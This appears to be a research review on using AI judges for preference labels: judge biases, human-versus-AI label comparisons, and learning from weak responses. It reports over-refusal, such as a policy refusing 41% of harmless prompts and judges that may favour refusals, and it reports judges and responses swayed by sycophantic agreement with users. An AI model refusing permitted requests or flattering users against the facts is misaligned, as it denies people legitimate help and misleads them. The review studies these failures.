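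Researchers can isolate a judge's mistakes by changing something that shouldn't matter and checking whether the verdict changes. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built such a test, JudgeBiasBench, in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. They took pairs of responses that people had labelled and used a language model to add a feature, such as confident wording, to the worse response and remove it from the better one. To test other biases, they changed the order of the responses or added a statement that most people preferred the worse one. The score is the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong after the change.

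Zhou and colleagues distinguish this kind of bias from ordinary error. If a judge accepts 7 as the square root of 36 however the answer is written, it has made an error about the content. The judge is biased if it normally chooses 6 but switches to 7 when the wrong response cites an impressive book.

| What the change favours | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
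| Longer response | 66% | 11% | 23% | 31% |
| Attractive formatting | 41% | 22% | 18% | 14% |
| Citations and authorities | 28% | 3% | 11% | 6% |
| Specific details and numbers | 46% | 2% | 10% | 6% |
| Agreement with the user | 40% | 8% | 9% | 15% |
| Response in first position | 53% | 10% | 8% | 9% |
| Supposed majority opinion | 44% | 20% | 15% | 9% |
| Response without a mention of race | 22% | 13% | 14% | 26% |
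| All twelve biases | 35% | 10% | 12% | 12% |

The judges from 2025 are about three times as robust as GPT-3.5-Turbo overall. They improved most on length, first position and specific details, where the rate at which they were misled fell by roughly 35 to 55 percentage points. Length and formatting still mislead them fairly often. One of them, o4-mini, did worse than GPT-3.5-Turbo on the race test, which adds a statement such as "I am black" to the better response. None of the judges is newer than 2025, so these rates may overstate the biases of current models.

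Some of the remaining flips are probably due to instability rather than bias, because a judge's verdict on a close pair can change for no systematic reason. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 384 verdicts went from right to wrong but 291 went from wrong to right, so overall accuracy fell only from 84% to 82%. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118, and accuracy fell from 69% to 48%. By this measure, the newer judge has improved far more than the headline rates suggest.

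However, two features of the test could hide bias. After rewriting a pair, Zhou and colleagues kept it only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still preferred the better response. This removed pairs in which the rewriting damaged the better response, but also pairs in which the new style misled Gemini, and those might have misled other strong judges too. The position test detects only a preference for the first response, so a judge that favors the second could do well on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second response 61% of the time in Wedgwood and colleagues' data, which had the responses in random order.

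Accuracy doesn't reveal these differences. Two reward models in the benchmark were each right on about 83% of the original pairs, but one changed to the wrong answer 11% of the time and the other did so 23% of the time.

### When the person is wrong

People also reward features that have little to do with quality. Of the 40 traits Findeis and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16) had the highest strengths, ahead of factual correctness (0.11). The voters weren't necessarily mistaken, because longer answers often contain more useful information.

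The evidence that people make errors is better when they choose a factually wrong response. In about 5% of the Arena pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash marked one response as more willing to agree with the user despite the facts. The figures imply that users, who were voting on answers to their own prompts, chose that response nearly two-thirds of the time. On MultiPref, where annotators judged responses to prompts that other people had written, they chose it about a third of the time. But Gemini agreed with the researchers about which response was more factual in only 64% of cases, so some of these choices may not have been errors. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) also cites earlier research in which people judged assertive responses to be more factual than they were.

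Chen and colleagues examined whether people reward what they say they value. They used PRISM, in which 1,396 people rated the importance of several qualities of AI responses and then scored responses to their own prompts. The average importance, out of 100, was 90 for helpfulness, 89 for factual accuracy and 81 for safety. Participants did not rate the importance of length, formatting or refusal language, yet these features predicted their scores at least as well as text measures designed to capture the qualities they did rate.

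A mismatch between stated values and scores could mean that people don't know what influences them, or that a program's measure of "factual" is a poor match for what readers perceive as factual. Chen and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. People who put a high priority on a quality favoured responses from models that other participants had perceived as strong on that quality, but not responses that scored higher on the text measure of it.

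Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their scores, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. Participants' general priorities didn't predict this weight. A developer checking whether an AI judge favors long answers as much as users do would therefore learn more from users' comments on actual responses than from asking them how much they value helpfulness.

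What people engage with may differ from what either human or AI judges prefer. For *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers from the question-and-answer site Quora, its Chinese counterpart Zhihu, and Reddit. They ranked the answers to each question by votes and divided them into four levels of engagement. They then asked language models to write an answer for each level, and scored all the answers for logic, emotional appeal and expressive style.

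When the target was higher engagement, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. Among the real answers, engagement rose with emotional appeal and expressive style and fell slightly with explicit reasoning. Zhang and colleagues used the models' answers to derive a rule for predicting engagement, but it did not work on real answers, with correlations between −0.04 and −0.10.

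This experiment tests what models write when asked to be popular, which may differ from what they would choose as judges. Votes are also a doubtful measure of quality, since they depend on who saw an answer and when. In a separate test, people compared real answers with AI answers that the researchers had edited to remove excessive explanation. They preferred the edited AI answers 67% of the time, although they more often recognised the real ones as human. People choosing between two answers therefore don't necessarily pick the kind of text that attracts votes on a website, and preference labels record only the choice.

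### When they value different things

Some disagreements have no correct side. When one response is more helpful and the other is more cautious, the label depends on which quality the labeler thinks matters more. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call the labeler's freedom to decide "alignment discretion", by analogy with the discretion that judges have in court.

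GPT-4o compared pairs of responses from two datasets of human safety labels, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF. For each pair, it decided which response, if either, better followed each of 21 principles, including "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". The principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of pairs. On the rest, they either all favored the same response or favored neither.

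An annotator's choices when principles conflict show which principles the annotator prioritises. If "be helpful" favours one response and "reject cruelty" the other, the annotator's choice counts as a win for the principle that favours the chosen response. Buyl and colleagues gave each principle a weight w and chose the weights so that σ(w₁ − w₂) came as close as possible to the share of conflicts that the first principle won. This is the Bradley–Terry model with principles in place of responses. To compare two annotators, they ranked the principles by each annotator's weights and calculated the percentage of pairs of principles that the two rankings put in a different order. Identical rankings give 0%, and unrelated ones give about 50%.

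| Compared with people's general preference | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the human labels (Llama-3 8B) | 14% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% | 16% |
| People asked which response is more helpful | – | 26% |
| People asked which response is safer | – | 32% |

On HH-RLHF, people gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty. The three AI judges generally ranked support for democracy and human rights, and respect for non-Western views, near the top. The standard errors are around three to six points, so the differences between GPT-4o and Claude are too small to interpret.

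On PKU-SafeRLHF (the last two rows), changing the question put to people altered the ranking at least as much as replacing them with GPT-4o. Some of the apparent difference between human and AI values may therefore come from differences in instructions.

When the principles agreed on which response was better, people still chose the other one on 29% of pairs in HH-RLHF and 14% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but they could be any of the three kinds of disagreement. The person may have been careless, GPT-4o may have misapplied a principle, or the person may have cared about something that isn't on the list. GPT-4o went against the consensus on less than 1% of pairs, but that consensus came from its own reading of the principles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against it on 9% of pairs in HH-RLHF and 7% in PKU-SafeRLHF, so another AI judge sometimes rejects that reading.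 To separate the explanations, researchers would need to ask people for their reasons and have other people check GPT-4o's decisions.

The evidence on refusals has the same limitation. A judge that prefers a refusal may have overestimated the danger of a request, or it may put more weight on avoiding harm than the person does. How cautious a judge looks also depends on which people it is compared with. According to Findeis and colleagues' figures, when one response refused more than the other, people chose the one that refused more in about 13% of cases on Chatbot Arena, 34% on PRISM and 59% on MultiPref. A judge that chose that response half the time would look too cautious against the first two datasets and too permissive against the third. The prompts also differ between datasets, so the variation isn't purely a difference between people.

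## Can AI labels replace human labels?

AI judges often disagree with people on a fifth or more of preference pairs, but a model trained on AI labels could still turn out as good as one trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues were the first to test this directly, in a 2023 study that they revised in 2024.

### The first direct comparison

Lee and colleagues began with existing human labels for three tasks: about 92,000 pairs of Reddit post summaries, and two sets of more than 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. PaLM 2 Large then labelled the same pairs. For each task, the researchers trained one reward model on the human labels and one on the AI labels, and used each to train a copy of the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small. The baseline was the small model before any preference training.

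Human raters ranked the responses to each prompt, with three raters per prompt and no ties allowed. These are the resulting win rates, along with estimates of what they would have been if the responses had been equally long:

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful replies | Helpful replies, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
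| RLHF against baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

On the harmlessness task, many responses were equally safe, so raters judged each one separately as harmful or harmless. They rated 88% of the RLAIF policy's responses harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the baseline.

RLAIF's lead on harmlessness was statistically significant. On summaries and helpful replies, RLAIF and RLHF did not differ significantly, so chance could easily produce gaps this small between two equally good policies. The policies may still differ in quality. In a comparison of 500 prompts, for example, a measured win rate of 50% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 46% to 54%. To show equivalence, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference matters and then collect enough comparisons to rule it out.

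Two policies can also win equally often while making different mistakes. Lee and colleagues noticed that the RLHF policy sometimes invented details, such as the age of a post's author, while the RLAIF policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences. When raters scored 70 examples without knowing which policy wrote them, the differences weren't significant, but a sample that small would reveal only a large difference.

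An AI judge also had some influence on which policies the raters saw. For each policy, the researchers picked four versions from different points in training and had a language model compare their responses with the baseline's. They chose the final version using those results and by reading about a dozen examples. The RLHF policy was therefore also selected partly by an AI judge, which may have made the two policies more alike.

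The reward models differed more than the policies did, so a reward model's agreement with human labels poorly predicted how much people would like the final policy. On new pairs of responses, the reward model trained on human labels matched people's choices 79% of the time for summaries and 76% for helpful replies. The one trained on AI labels did so 74% and 68% of the time. Perhaps many of its extra mistakes were on close pairs, where choosing the wrong response does little harm.

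### The effect of length

Both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline, averaging 164 characters for RLAIF and 161 for RLHF, compared with 132 for the baseline. To estimate the effect of length, Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts a rater's choice from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then calculated the win rate for summaries of equal length.

The length correction removes more than half of each policy's margin over the baseline on summaries, but little of the margin on helpful replies. It reduces the RLAIF and RLHF margins by similar amounts, so it weakens the case for preference training on summaries more than the case for replacing human labels. A longer summary can also be better because it covers more of the post, so the correction may remove some real gains in quality.

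Lee and colleagues also tried the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which comes from online forums. After the length correction, neither RLHF nor RLAIF brought a meaningful improvement over the baseline. Since neither set of labels helped, this result doesn't show whether AI labels can replace human ones.

### Why AI labels did better on harmlessness

The AI judge may have applied a written standard more consistently than people did, though the standard was short. The prompt asked which of two responses was more harmful and gave two worked examples. In one, a user asks how to embezzle money, and the safer response dodges the question. In the other, a user wants to put ransomware on someone's computer, and the safer response explains what ransomware is and how to protect against it.

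Alternatively, the human labels may have been unusually noisy. They come from Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, on which annotators agree with each other only about 63% of the time, according to Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a separate reward model on each of 39 public datasets, and the one trained on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF did worst. It matched human preferences in a general benchmark only 42% of the time, which is below chance. Noise alone would not push the rate below 50%, however. A reward model that had learned only to favour cautious replies could also fail a test that mostly rewards helpfulness.

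The judge may also have favoured refusals more than people do, as some newer judges do. Lee and colleagues' raters checked only for harm, so a policy that refused every request would have had a harmless rate of 100%.

New human labels could distinguish between these explanations. If several people labelled each pair under the original instructions and a policy trained on the majority choice came close to 88%, noise would be the likely cause. If a policy trained on single labels came close to 88% once people used the judge's prompt and examples, the written standard would be the better explanation.

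To check for excessive refusal, researchers need to test harmless requests that look dangerous as well as harmful ones. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) did this with a policy trained on 465 pairs, which were labeled by applying fixed rules to a language model's descriptions of each prompt and response. The policy refused 85% of 655 toxic prompts, but also 41% of 1,319 harmless ones that resembled unsafe requests. Testing only toxic prompts would have made the policy look safe and missed its refusals of harmless ones. Lee and colleagues reported no test of this kind, so refusals could account for some or all of RLAIF's 12-point lead.

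### Later comparisons

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used DPO to train policies on the same pairs with different labels. These were the win rates:

| Source of labels | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.2% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | 59.2% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.4% | – |

GPT-4o's labels were almost as good as human labels for summaries, which fits Lee and colleagues' result. On HH-RLHF they were 6.5 points worse. If an AI judge picked the winners, its bias would probably have favoured the policy trained on AI labels, so that bias couldn't explain why human labels did better.

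Galatolo and Beloucif compared human labels with those of a small classifier. They trained the classifier on 500 labelled pairs to predict the better response using a language model's internal activations, then used it to label up to 50,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. With DPO, the policy trained on the original human labels beat the one trained on the classifier's labels in 61% to 67% of comparisons across five models. With IPO, a variant of DPO designed to avoid overfitting, the policy trained on the classifier's labels won more often for three of the five.

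One of those IPO results looks more like a failed training run than a success for the classifier. With Qwen 3 14B, the policy trained on the classifier's labels beat the one trained on human labels 85% of the time, and beat one trained on random labels 88% of the time. Taken at face value, this would mean that human labels were hardly better than random ones. Another language model, Qwen 2.5 14B, judged the responses, but four people who checked 250 pairs found the same overall pattern.

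Liu and colleagues tested label sources on reward models instead of policies. They started with a reward model trained on carefully checked pairs and added more pairs from public datasets. The average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points when a group of language models had filtered the new pairs, and by 2.3 points when people had filtered them.

Much of the human advantage depended on the help annotators had. In a separate experiment, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. This may not be a real gain, since the sets of pairs used in the experiment could themselves differ by up to 0.6 points. Notes from a language model on the task and what to look for increased the gain to 1.1 points. The best human labels in this study came from annotators who could also use search engines and language models, and these labels raised the score by 3.2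 points.

Liu and colleagues also compared unaided people and language models with the labels from their full procedure. On pairs with a fairly objective answer, people matched those labels 81% of the time and language models 75%. On subjective pairs, people matched them 76% of the time and language models 63%. But language models were more efficient and reliable than the annotators on mathematics and code, where the annotators often lacked expertise.

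Comparisons between whole datasets are harder to interpret, because the prompts and responses differ as well as the labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 pairs labeled by more than 6,400 people, who weren't allowed to use language models. The best reward models trained on it scored about five points higher on two benchmarks than the same starting model trained on any of three earlier datasets. Two of the earlier datasets contain some AI labels, but *HelpSteer3-Preference* also has more varied prompts and strict filtering, which kept the three labels that agreed most on each pair and dropped pairs where even those differed widely.

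Benchmark scores also depend on the criteria used to judge answers. The reward model that Wang and colleagues trained only on code was right on just 55% of one benchmark's coding questions. They suggest this is because their annotators also considered comments and style, while the benchmark's criterion is only whether the code works.

### Circular evaluation

Many later studies use an AI judge to decide which policy is better. The result can be misleading if the judge shares the preferences of the AI labeller that supplied the training labels. Suppose a policy trained on AI labels is compared with one trained on human labels on 100 prompts. They are equally good on 80 prompts, and each wins 40. On the other 20, they differ only in formatting, which the first policy learned from its AI labels. People split 10 to 10 on these prompts, but a judge with preferences similar to the labeller's picks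 the first policy on 18. That policy's overall win rate is 50% with people and 58% with the AI judge.

Galatolo and Beloucif's results show how much the choice of reference labels can matter. Qwen 3 14B matched 90% of the labels in the Nectar dataset and 71% in UltraFeedback, both labelled by GPT-4, but only 47% in HH-RLHF, which was labelled by people. The source of the labels can't explain the whole difference, since HH-RLHF is noisy and PaLM 2 Large matched around 70% of its labels. But a developer who tested the Qwen judge only on Nectar would mistake agreement with GPT-4 for agreement with people.

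The same problem affects tests of reward models. Wang and colleagues point out that RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, favours reward models trained on GPT-4's labels because GPT-4 determined some of the benchmark's correct answers. They trained their own policies using human labels but used AI judges to score them. On MT-Bench, for example, their best policy's score from GPT-4 Turbo rose from 8.29 to 9.24 after training.

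Some experiments use no human judgments. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a "gold-standard" AI judge labels the training data for other judges. In some of Xia and colleagues' experiments, a strong language model replaces the human annotators and GPT-4o mini scores the results. Such experiments can test whether a method recovers a known set of preferences, but they can't show whether people would like the resulting model.

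Researchers often check their AI evaluator against a sample of human choices. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) reports that GPT-5 nano agreed with individual annotators on 62% to 78% of answers to engineering questions, while the annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), a panel of three models gave Llama 3.1 70B a 66% win rate over Llama 3.1 8B on 100 prompts, and people gave it 63%. The panel and the people agreed on only 74 of the prompts, but their disagreements nearly cancelled out in the win rates.

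Disagreements between AI and human judges cancel out only when they favour both policies about equally. If one policy was trained on labels from a judge similar to the evaluator, the disagreements are likely to favour that policy. *Preference Leakage* (2025) calls a related problem contamination. Its prompt includes instructions to ignore the order, length and names of the responses, but these don't cover other preferences that the labelling judge and the evaluator share. Choosing an evaluator from another company may not be enough either, since Wedgwood and colleagues' three judges came from different companies and agreed with each other more than with people. Human evaluation avoids the problem if the evaluators are the people whose preferences matter.

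### How much AI labels save

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label costs $0.06, based on GPT-4's 2023 prices and two queries per label, each with 830 tokens of input and 61 of output. They estimated $0.67 for a human label, assuming that someone reads 304 words at about $0.11 per 50 words. At those prices, labelling all 92,000 summary pairs would cost about $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with people.

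Liu and colleagues estimate that their human labels cost $0.10 to $0.70 each, but some of the researchers labelled pairs without pay. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months. Collecting several opinions on each pair multiplies the cost, and Wang and colleagues used three to five annotators per pair.

AI labels can also carry legal restrictions. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI's terms of use limit some commercial uses of datasets labelled by GPT-4, so a developer may be unable to use cheap labels even when they are good enough.

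### Where AI labels can replace human ones

The evidence that AI labels can replace human labels is strongest for summaries of everyday posts, where two comparisons found little difference between them. For general dialogue, Lee and colleagues found that the two kinds of label gave similar results, but Xu and colleagues found that human labels worked better. AI labels are also a reasonable choice for mathematics and code when the AI judge can check the answer or run the program.

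Whether AI labels can replace human labels is mostly untested in expert fields. In 2025, Wang and colleagues knew of no evidence on how well language models label preferences compared with human specialists. They recruited people with relevant degrees for science questions and software engineers for code, and noted that leading AI companies still hire specialists to label data. Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard in areas such as medicine, law and employment.

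*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared scientists' preferences between hypotheses with the choices of Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and a research version of o4-mini. The AI models' choices depended strongly on the order of the hypotheses and on whether the question asked which was better or which was worse. Labels from such judges would contain errors unrelated to scientific merit, which is a reason for caution about replacing human labels.

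Developers of mental health systems have used experts for part of the labelling. *Eeyore* (2025) describes a chatbot that simulates people with depression. After a round of preference training based on a model's judgments, ten mental health professionals compared pairs of its responses and clearly preferred one in 82% of 317 cases. The developers used 250 of these labels for a final round of training. In *MentalHospital* (2026), clinicians provide labels for an AI evaluator of psychiatric consultations when its confidence is low. Neither example shows that AI labels would have failed, because showing this would require an AI judge to label the same cases.

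Personal taste is difficult to judge for a different reason, which is that a judge can't infer what a particular user likes from the two responses alone. Xu and colleagues make a similar point about companies that adapt a model to their own needs. Often only the company's experts can see all the data, so it is hard for an outside developer to write good instructions for an AI judge.

The evidence on preferences that vary between cultures is indirect. Galatolo and Beloucif examined language models' internal activations on PRISM, whose participants come from many countries. Before instruction and preference training, the average activations for chosen and rejected responses differed clearly. In the trained versions, much or all of that difference had disappeared. They conclude that such models are poor judges for people whose preferences differ from those in the training data. But a model's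 activations are not the same as the labels it would give, and the researchers had no access to the original participants, so they could not test how well trained policies served them. A direct test would collect labels on new pairs from people in one of these communities, then compare a policy trained on those labels with one trained on an AI judge's labels.

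## Does the AI judge have to be stronger than the model it trains?

Developers usually pick a judge that is stronger than the policy. Lee and colleagues, for example, used PaLM 2 Large to label pairs for PaLM 2 Extra-Small. But researchers have also improved policies with a judge of the same size, or with no judge.

A strong judge could help because its labels may be more accurate than a weak judge's. The policy may also learn from better responses, because developers often have the judge or a similar model write some of the responses in the pairs. If most of the benefit comes from those responses, a developer could skip the labels and train the policy to imitate the strong model.

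### Imitating the judge instead of using its labels

In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) compared these options using models from 2023 and early 2024. They trained Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek models on prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

Some copies of each model only imitated a teacher, a stronger model that had answered every prompt. Others imitated the teacher on 10% of the prompts, then trained with DPO on AI labels for the other 90%. Using so few prompts for imitation probably did little harm, because Llama 7B had improved only slightly when it imitated the teacher on more of them. The researchers scored the copies with AlpacaEval, in which an AI evaluator compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with those of an older model, in this case a version of GPT-3.

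| Teacher | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None | Starting point for comparison |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Clearly better, sometimes by over 10 points, but only slightly better for Llama 7B |
| GPT-4 | None | As good as GPT-3.5 with GPT-4's labels, or better |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Little or no better than imitating GPT-4 alone |

The pattern was similar when Claude replaced GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues concluded that AI feedback had looked so effective partly because it made up for weak imitation data.

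The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the responses. In each pair, one response came from the teacher and the other from the policy after its imitation stage. When GPT-4 was the teacher, GPT-4 as judge probably chose its own response most of the time. The clearest evidence that labels help comes from the case with GPT-3.5 as the teacher, where GPT-4 contributed only labels and the policies still improved. But every judge was GPT-4 or Claude, so we don't know whether a weaker judge's labels would have worked as well.

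GPT-4 was both the judge and the evaluator, and it used the same prompt in both roles. This should favour policies trained on its labels, which makes the success of imitation more surprising. But GPT-4 may also favour text that resembles its own, which would help the policies that imitated it. Human raters could have shown which effect was larger.

To explain how imitation could do better than learning from preferences, Sharma and colleagues simulated a bandit problem, a repeated choice among fixed options with different rewards. Each of the 100 options stood for a possible response. The teacher's choices centred on the 80th percentile of reward and the student's on the 40th. One policy imitated 500,000 of the teacher's choices. Another learned from 500,000 pairs of the student's choices, labelled using the true rewards, and then followed the exact solution for the best policy with β = 0.1.

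Preference training improved the student, but imitation earned a higher average reward. A better judge couldn't have changed this, because the labels already came from the true rewards. The student's pairs rarely included the best options, so there was little good behaviour to reinforce. A smaller β would have moved the policy further, but it would also have made the policy depend more on the imperfect learned reward. Preference training could still earn more than imitation if the student sometimes chose better options than the teacher's.

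The simulation fits the language-model experiment only loosely, because the real pairs included a response from the teacher. It can't explain why labels added so little when that teacher was GPT-4. Part of the reason may be the model being trained. Llama 7B's win rate was 45.0% after training on pairs that included its own responses, and 47.6% after training on pairs that included Mistral 7B's. Mistral 7B reached 71.1% with its own responses and 68.5% with Llama's, so the starting model mattered far more than which of the two had written the responses.

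### A judge the same size as the policy

Lee and colleagues tested a weaker judge by replacing PaLM 2 Large with PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the same size as the policy. Human raters preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's in 68% of comparisons, compared with 71% when the larger model was the judge. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07), but a real difference of a few points is quite possible.

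The small judge's labels were much less accurate than the large judge's. When people confidently preferred one summary over another, the small judge matched their choice 62.7% of the time and the large judge 78.0% of the time.

Labels this poor can still be useful if the errors are random. Suppose everyone prefers the first response in a certain kind of pair, and a judge picks it 63% of the time, with random errors. A reward model trained on many of these labels would learn a score difference of log(0.63/0.37), or about 0.53. If the judge were right 78% of the time, the difference would be about 1.27. Both reward models would score the first response higher, and reducing β by about 58% when training with the weaker one would produce the same policy as training with the stronger one. More labels wouldn't fix a systematic bias, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out.

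Many of the small judge's errors may have been the less harmful kind. It often chose a response because of its position, and averaging over both orders made those labels uncertain instead of confidently wrong.

In a variant called direct RLAIF, the judge replaces the reward model, rating each response from 1 to 10 as the policy produces it. The reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the judge's probability for each and rescaled to between −1 and 1. With PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the judge, raters preferred the policy's summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time, and to those of the policy trained with ordinary same-size RLAIF 60% of the time.

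Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons for the improvement. Training a reward model to copy the judge may lose some of the judge's information. A reward model also learns from the starting policy's responses, so it goes out of date as the policy changes, whereas the judge can rate the new responses directly. The drawback is that the judge must run throughout training.

On helpful dialogue, direct RLAIF beat the baseline 66% of the time with the same model as both the judge and the starting policy. The policy improved without labels or responses from a stronger model. This is possible if a model writes good responses only some of the time but can often recognise them, because training can then make them more frequent.

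### Learning from two weak responses

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposed that a model can improve from preference pairs in which both responses are weaker than its own, provided that one is better than the other. The paper calls this difference in quality the delta.

The first experiment used UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-labelled pairs, after removing responses from any model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better (3B means three billion parameters). DPO on the remaining pairs raised the stronger Llama 3.1 8B's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.5. Training it to imitate the chosen responses instead lowered the score to 56.1.

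A second experiment shows how this can happen. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per response. After training to imitate responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two, it wrote 81, turning almost every word into a heading. When the labels were reversed, the number fell to 1.1, and when both responses had three headings, it barely changed. DPO had taught the model that more headings were better, and none of the pairs showed a response being rejected for having too many.

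In the main test, Geng and colleagues trained Tülu 3, an 8B model that had already learned from example answers. For each prompt, they labeled the response from the larger of two small models as chosen and the smaller model's as rejected, without using a judge. They compared the results with those from Tülu 3's original preference data, in which GPT-4o had scored responses from much stronger models at a cost of about $10,000.

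| Training pairs | Average score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Tülu 3's average score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original data with GPT-4o's labels | – | 63.0 |

The best small-model dataset matched the original data's score. Its chosen responses came from a model that scored slightly above Tülu 3's starting point, so the other two rows are clearer examples of learning from weaker responses. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks, which mostly test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, so they don't show whether people would like the resulting models equally well.

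Geng and colleagues then had GPT-4o label the best set of pairs. It agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of them, and training on its labels gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size rule's labels. Using a strong judge instead of a crude rule therefore made little difference on these pairs, except on AlpacaEval.

The size of the quality difference between the chosen and rejected responses mattered more. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Tülu 3's score generally rose with the average difference in ratings, up to about 0.55 points, and then levelled off. Two datasets, which paired the 72B model with the 32B and 14B models, made Tülu 3 worse. Both the chosen and rejected responses became less probable during training on these datasets, and the researchers suspect that Tülu 3 was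 learning to avoid responses much better than its own.

### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues proved that this kind of learning works in a much simpler setting, logistic regression. Each example x is a list of d random numbers, and the right answer is yes or no depending on which side of a plane x falls. The student and two teachers each answer using their own plane, so the accuracy of each depends only on how closely the direction of its plane matches that of the true plane.

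Training makes the better teacher's answer more probable and the worse teacher's answer less so. When the teachers agree, the two effects cancel. When they disagree, the better teacher is right more often than not. On average, the student therefore moves in the direction

θ_c / ‖θ_c‖ − θ_r / ‖θ_r‖

where θ_c describes the better teacher's plane and θ_r the worse teacher's. Dividing each by its length leaves only its direction. The better teacher is closer to the truth, so the difference points partly towards the truth even if both teachers are worse than the student.

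The difference also contains the teachers' mistakes. The student improves at first if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ · m

Here α_c, α_r and α₀ measure how well the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student match the truth, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than guessing. The number m measures how much the difference between the teachers would reinforce the student's existing mistakes. The left side grows with the difference between the teachers and shrinks as the student gets better.

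When the number of dimensions, d, is large, m is usually close to zero because unrelated mistakes rarely point in the same direction. If the student is right 80% of the time and the two teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs will help the student when d is more than 2,000.

The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, a plane that separates the two answers perfectly, and training that stops before the teachers' mistakes build up. The result for most teacher pairs also assumes that the teachers' mistakes are unrelated to the student's. This assumption is doubtful for language models, which learn from similar text and may share misconceptions.

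### Tests on other models

*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used only source models that scored below the student, Qwen3 8B. Its figures imply that training on the best single set of pairs labelled by model size raised the student's average score by 4.7 points on reasoning tasks and 3.0 on search tasks. The researchers then trained a separate set of changes to the student on each source's pairs. Merging these changes raised the gains to 6.8 and 7.3 points. Training on all the pairs in one run did worse than training on the best single set.

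In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that pairs from a 7B and a 3B model improved an 8B reasoning model about as much as pairs from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1, whose answers a program had checked for correctness. In another experiment, all four combinations of right and wrong answers raised the mathematics score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when the researchers deliberately chose wrong answers over right ones.

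Lee, Zhou and colleagues infer that much of the useful signal lies in the quality of the reasoning, whether or not the final answer is right. But some of the gain may come from preference training itself, whatever the labels. Results from Geng and colleagues suggest that the labels matter. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own responses to a weaker model's, its average score rose by 0.4 points, and when they reversed the labels it fell by 0.7. Training on random labels would help show how much of the gain depends on the labels.

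*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models whose developers adopted delta learning. For the reasoning version, they paired chosen responses from Qwen3 32B with rejected responses from Qwen3 0.6B. DPO on these pairs raised a 7B model's average score from 70.3 to 72.9, while imitating the 32B model's responses lowered it to 64.5. The 32B model averaged 83.2, much higher than the 7B model, so this result shows that contrast between responses helps, but not that the chosen responses can come from a weak model.

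For the version without long reasoning, the developers compared several kinds of preference data:

| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Existing data from OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| Newer judge and newer models writing responses | 55.4 |
| The same, always including responses from weak models | 56.3 |
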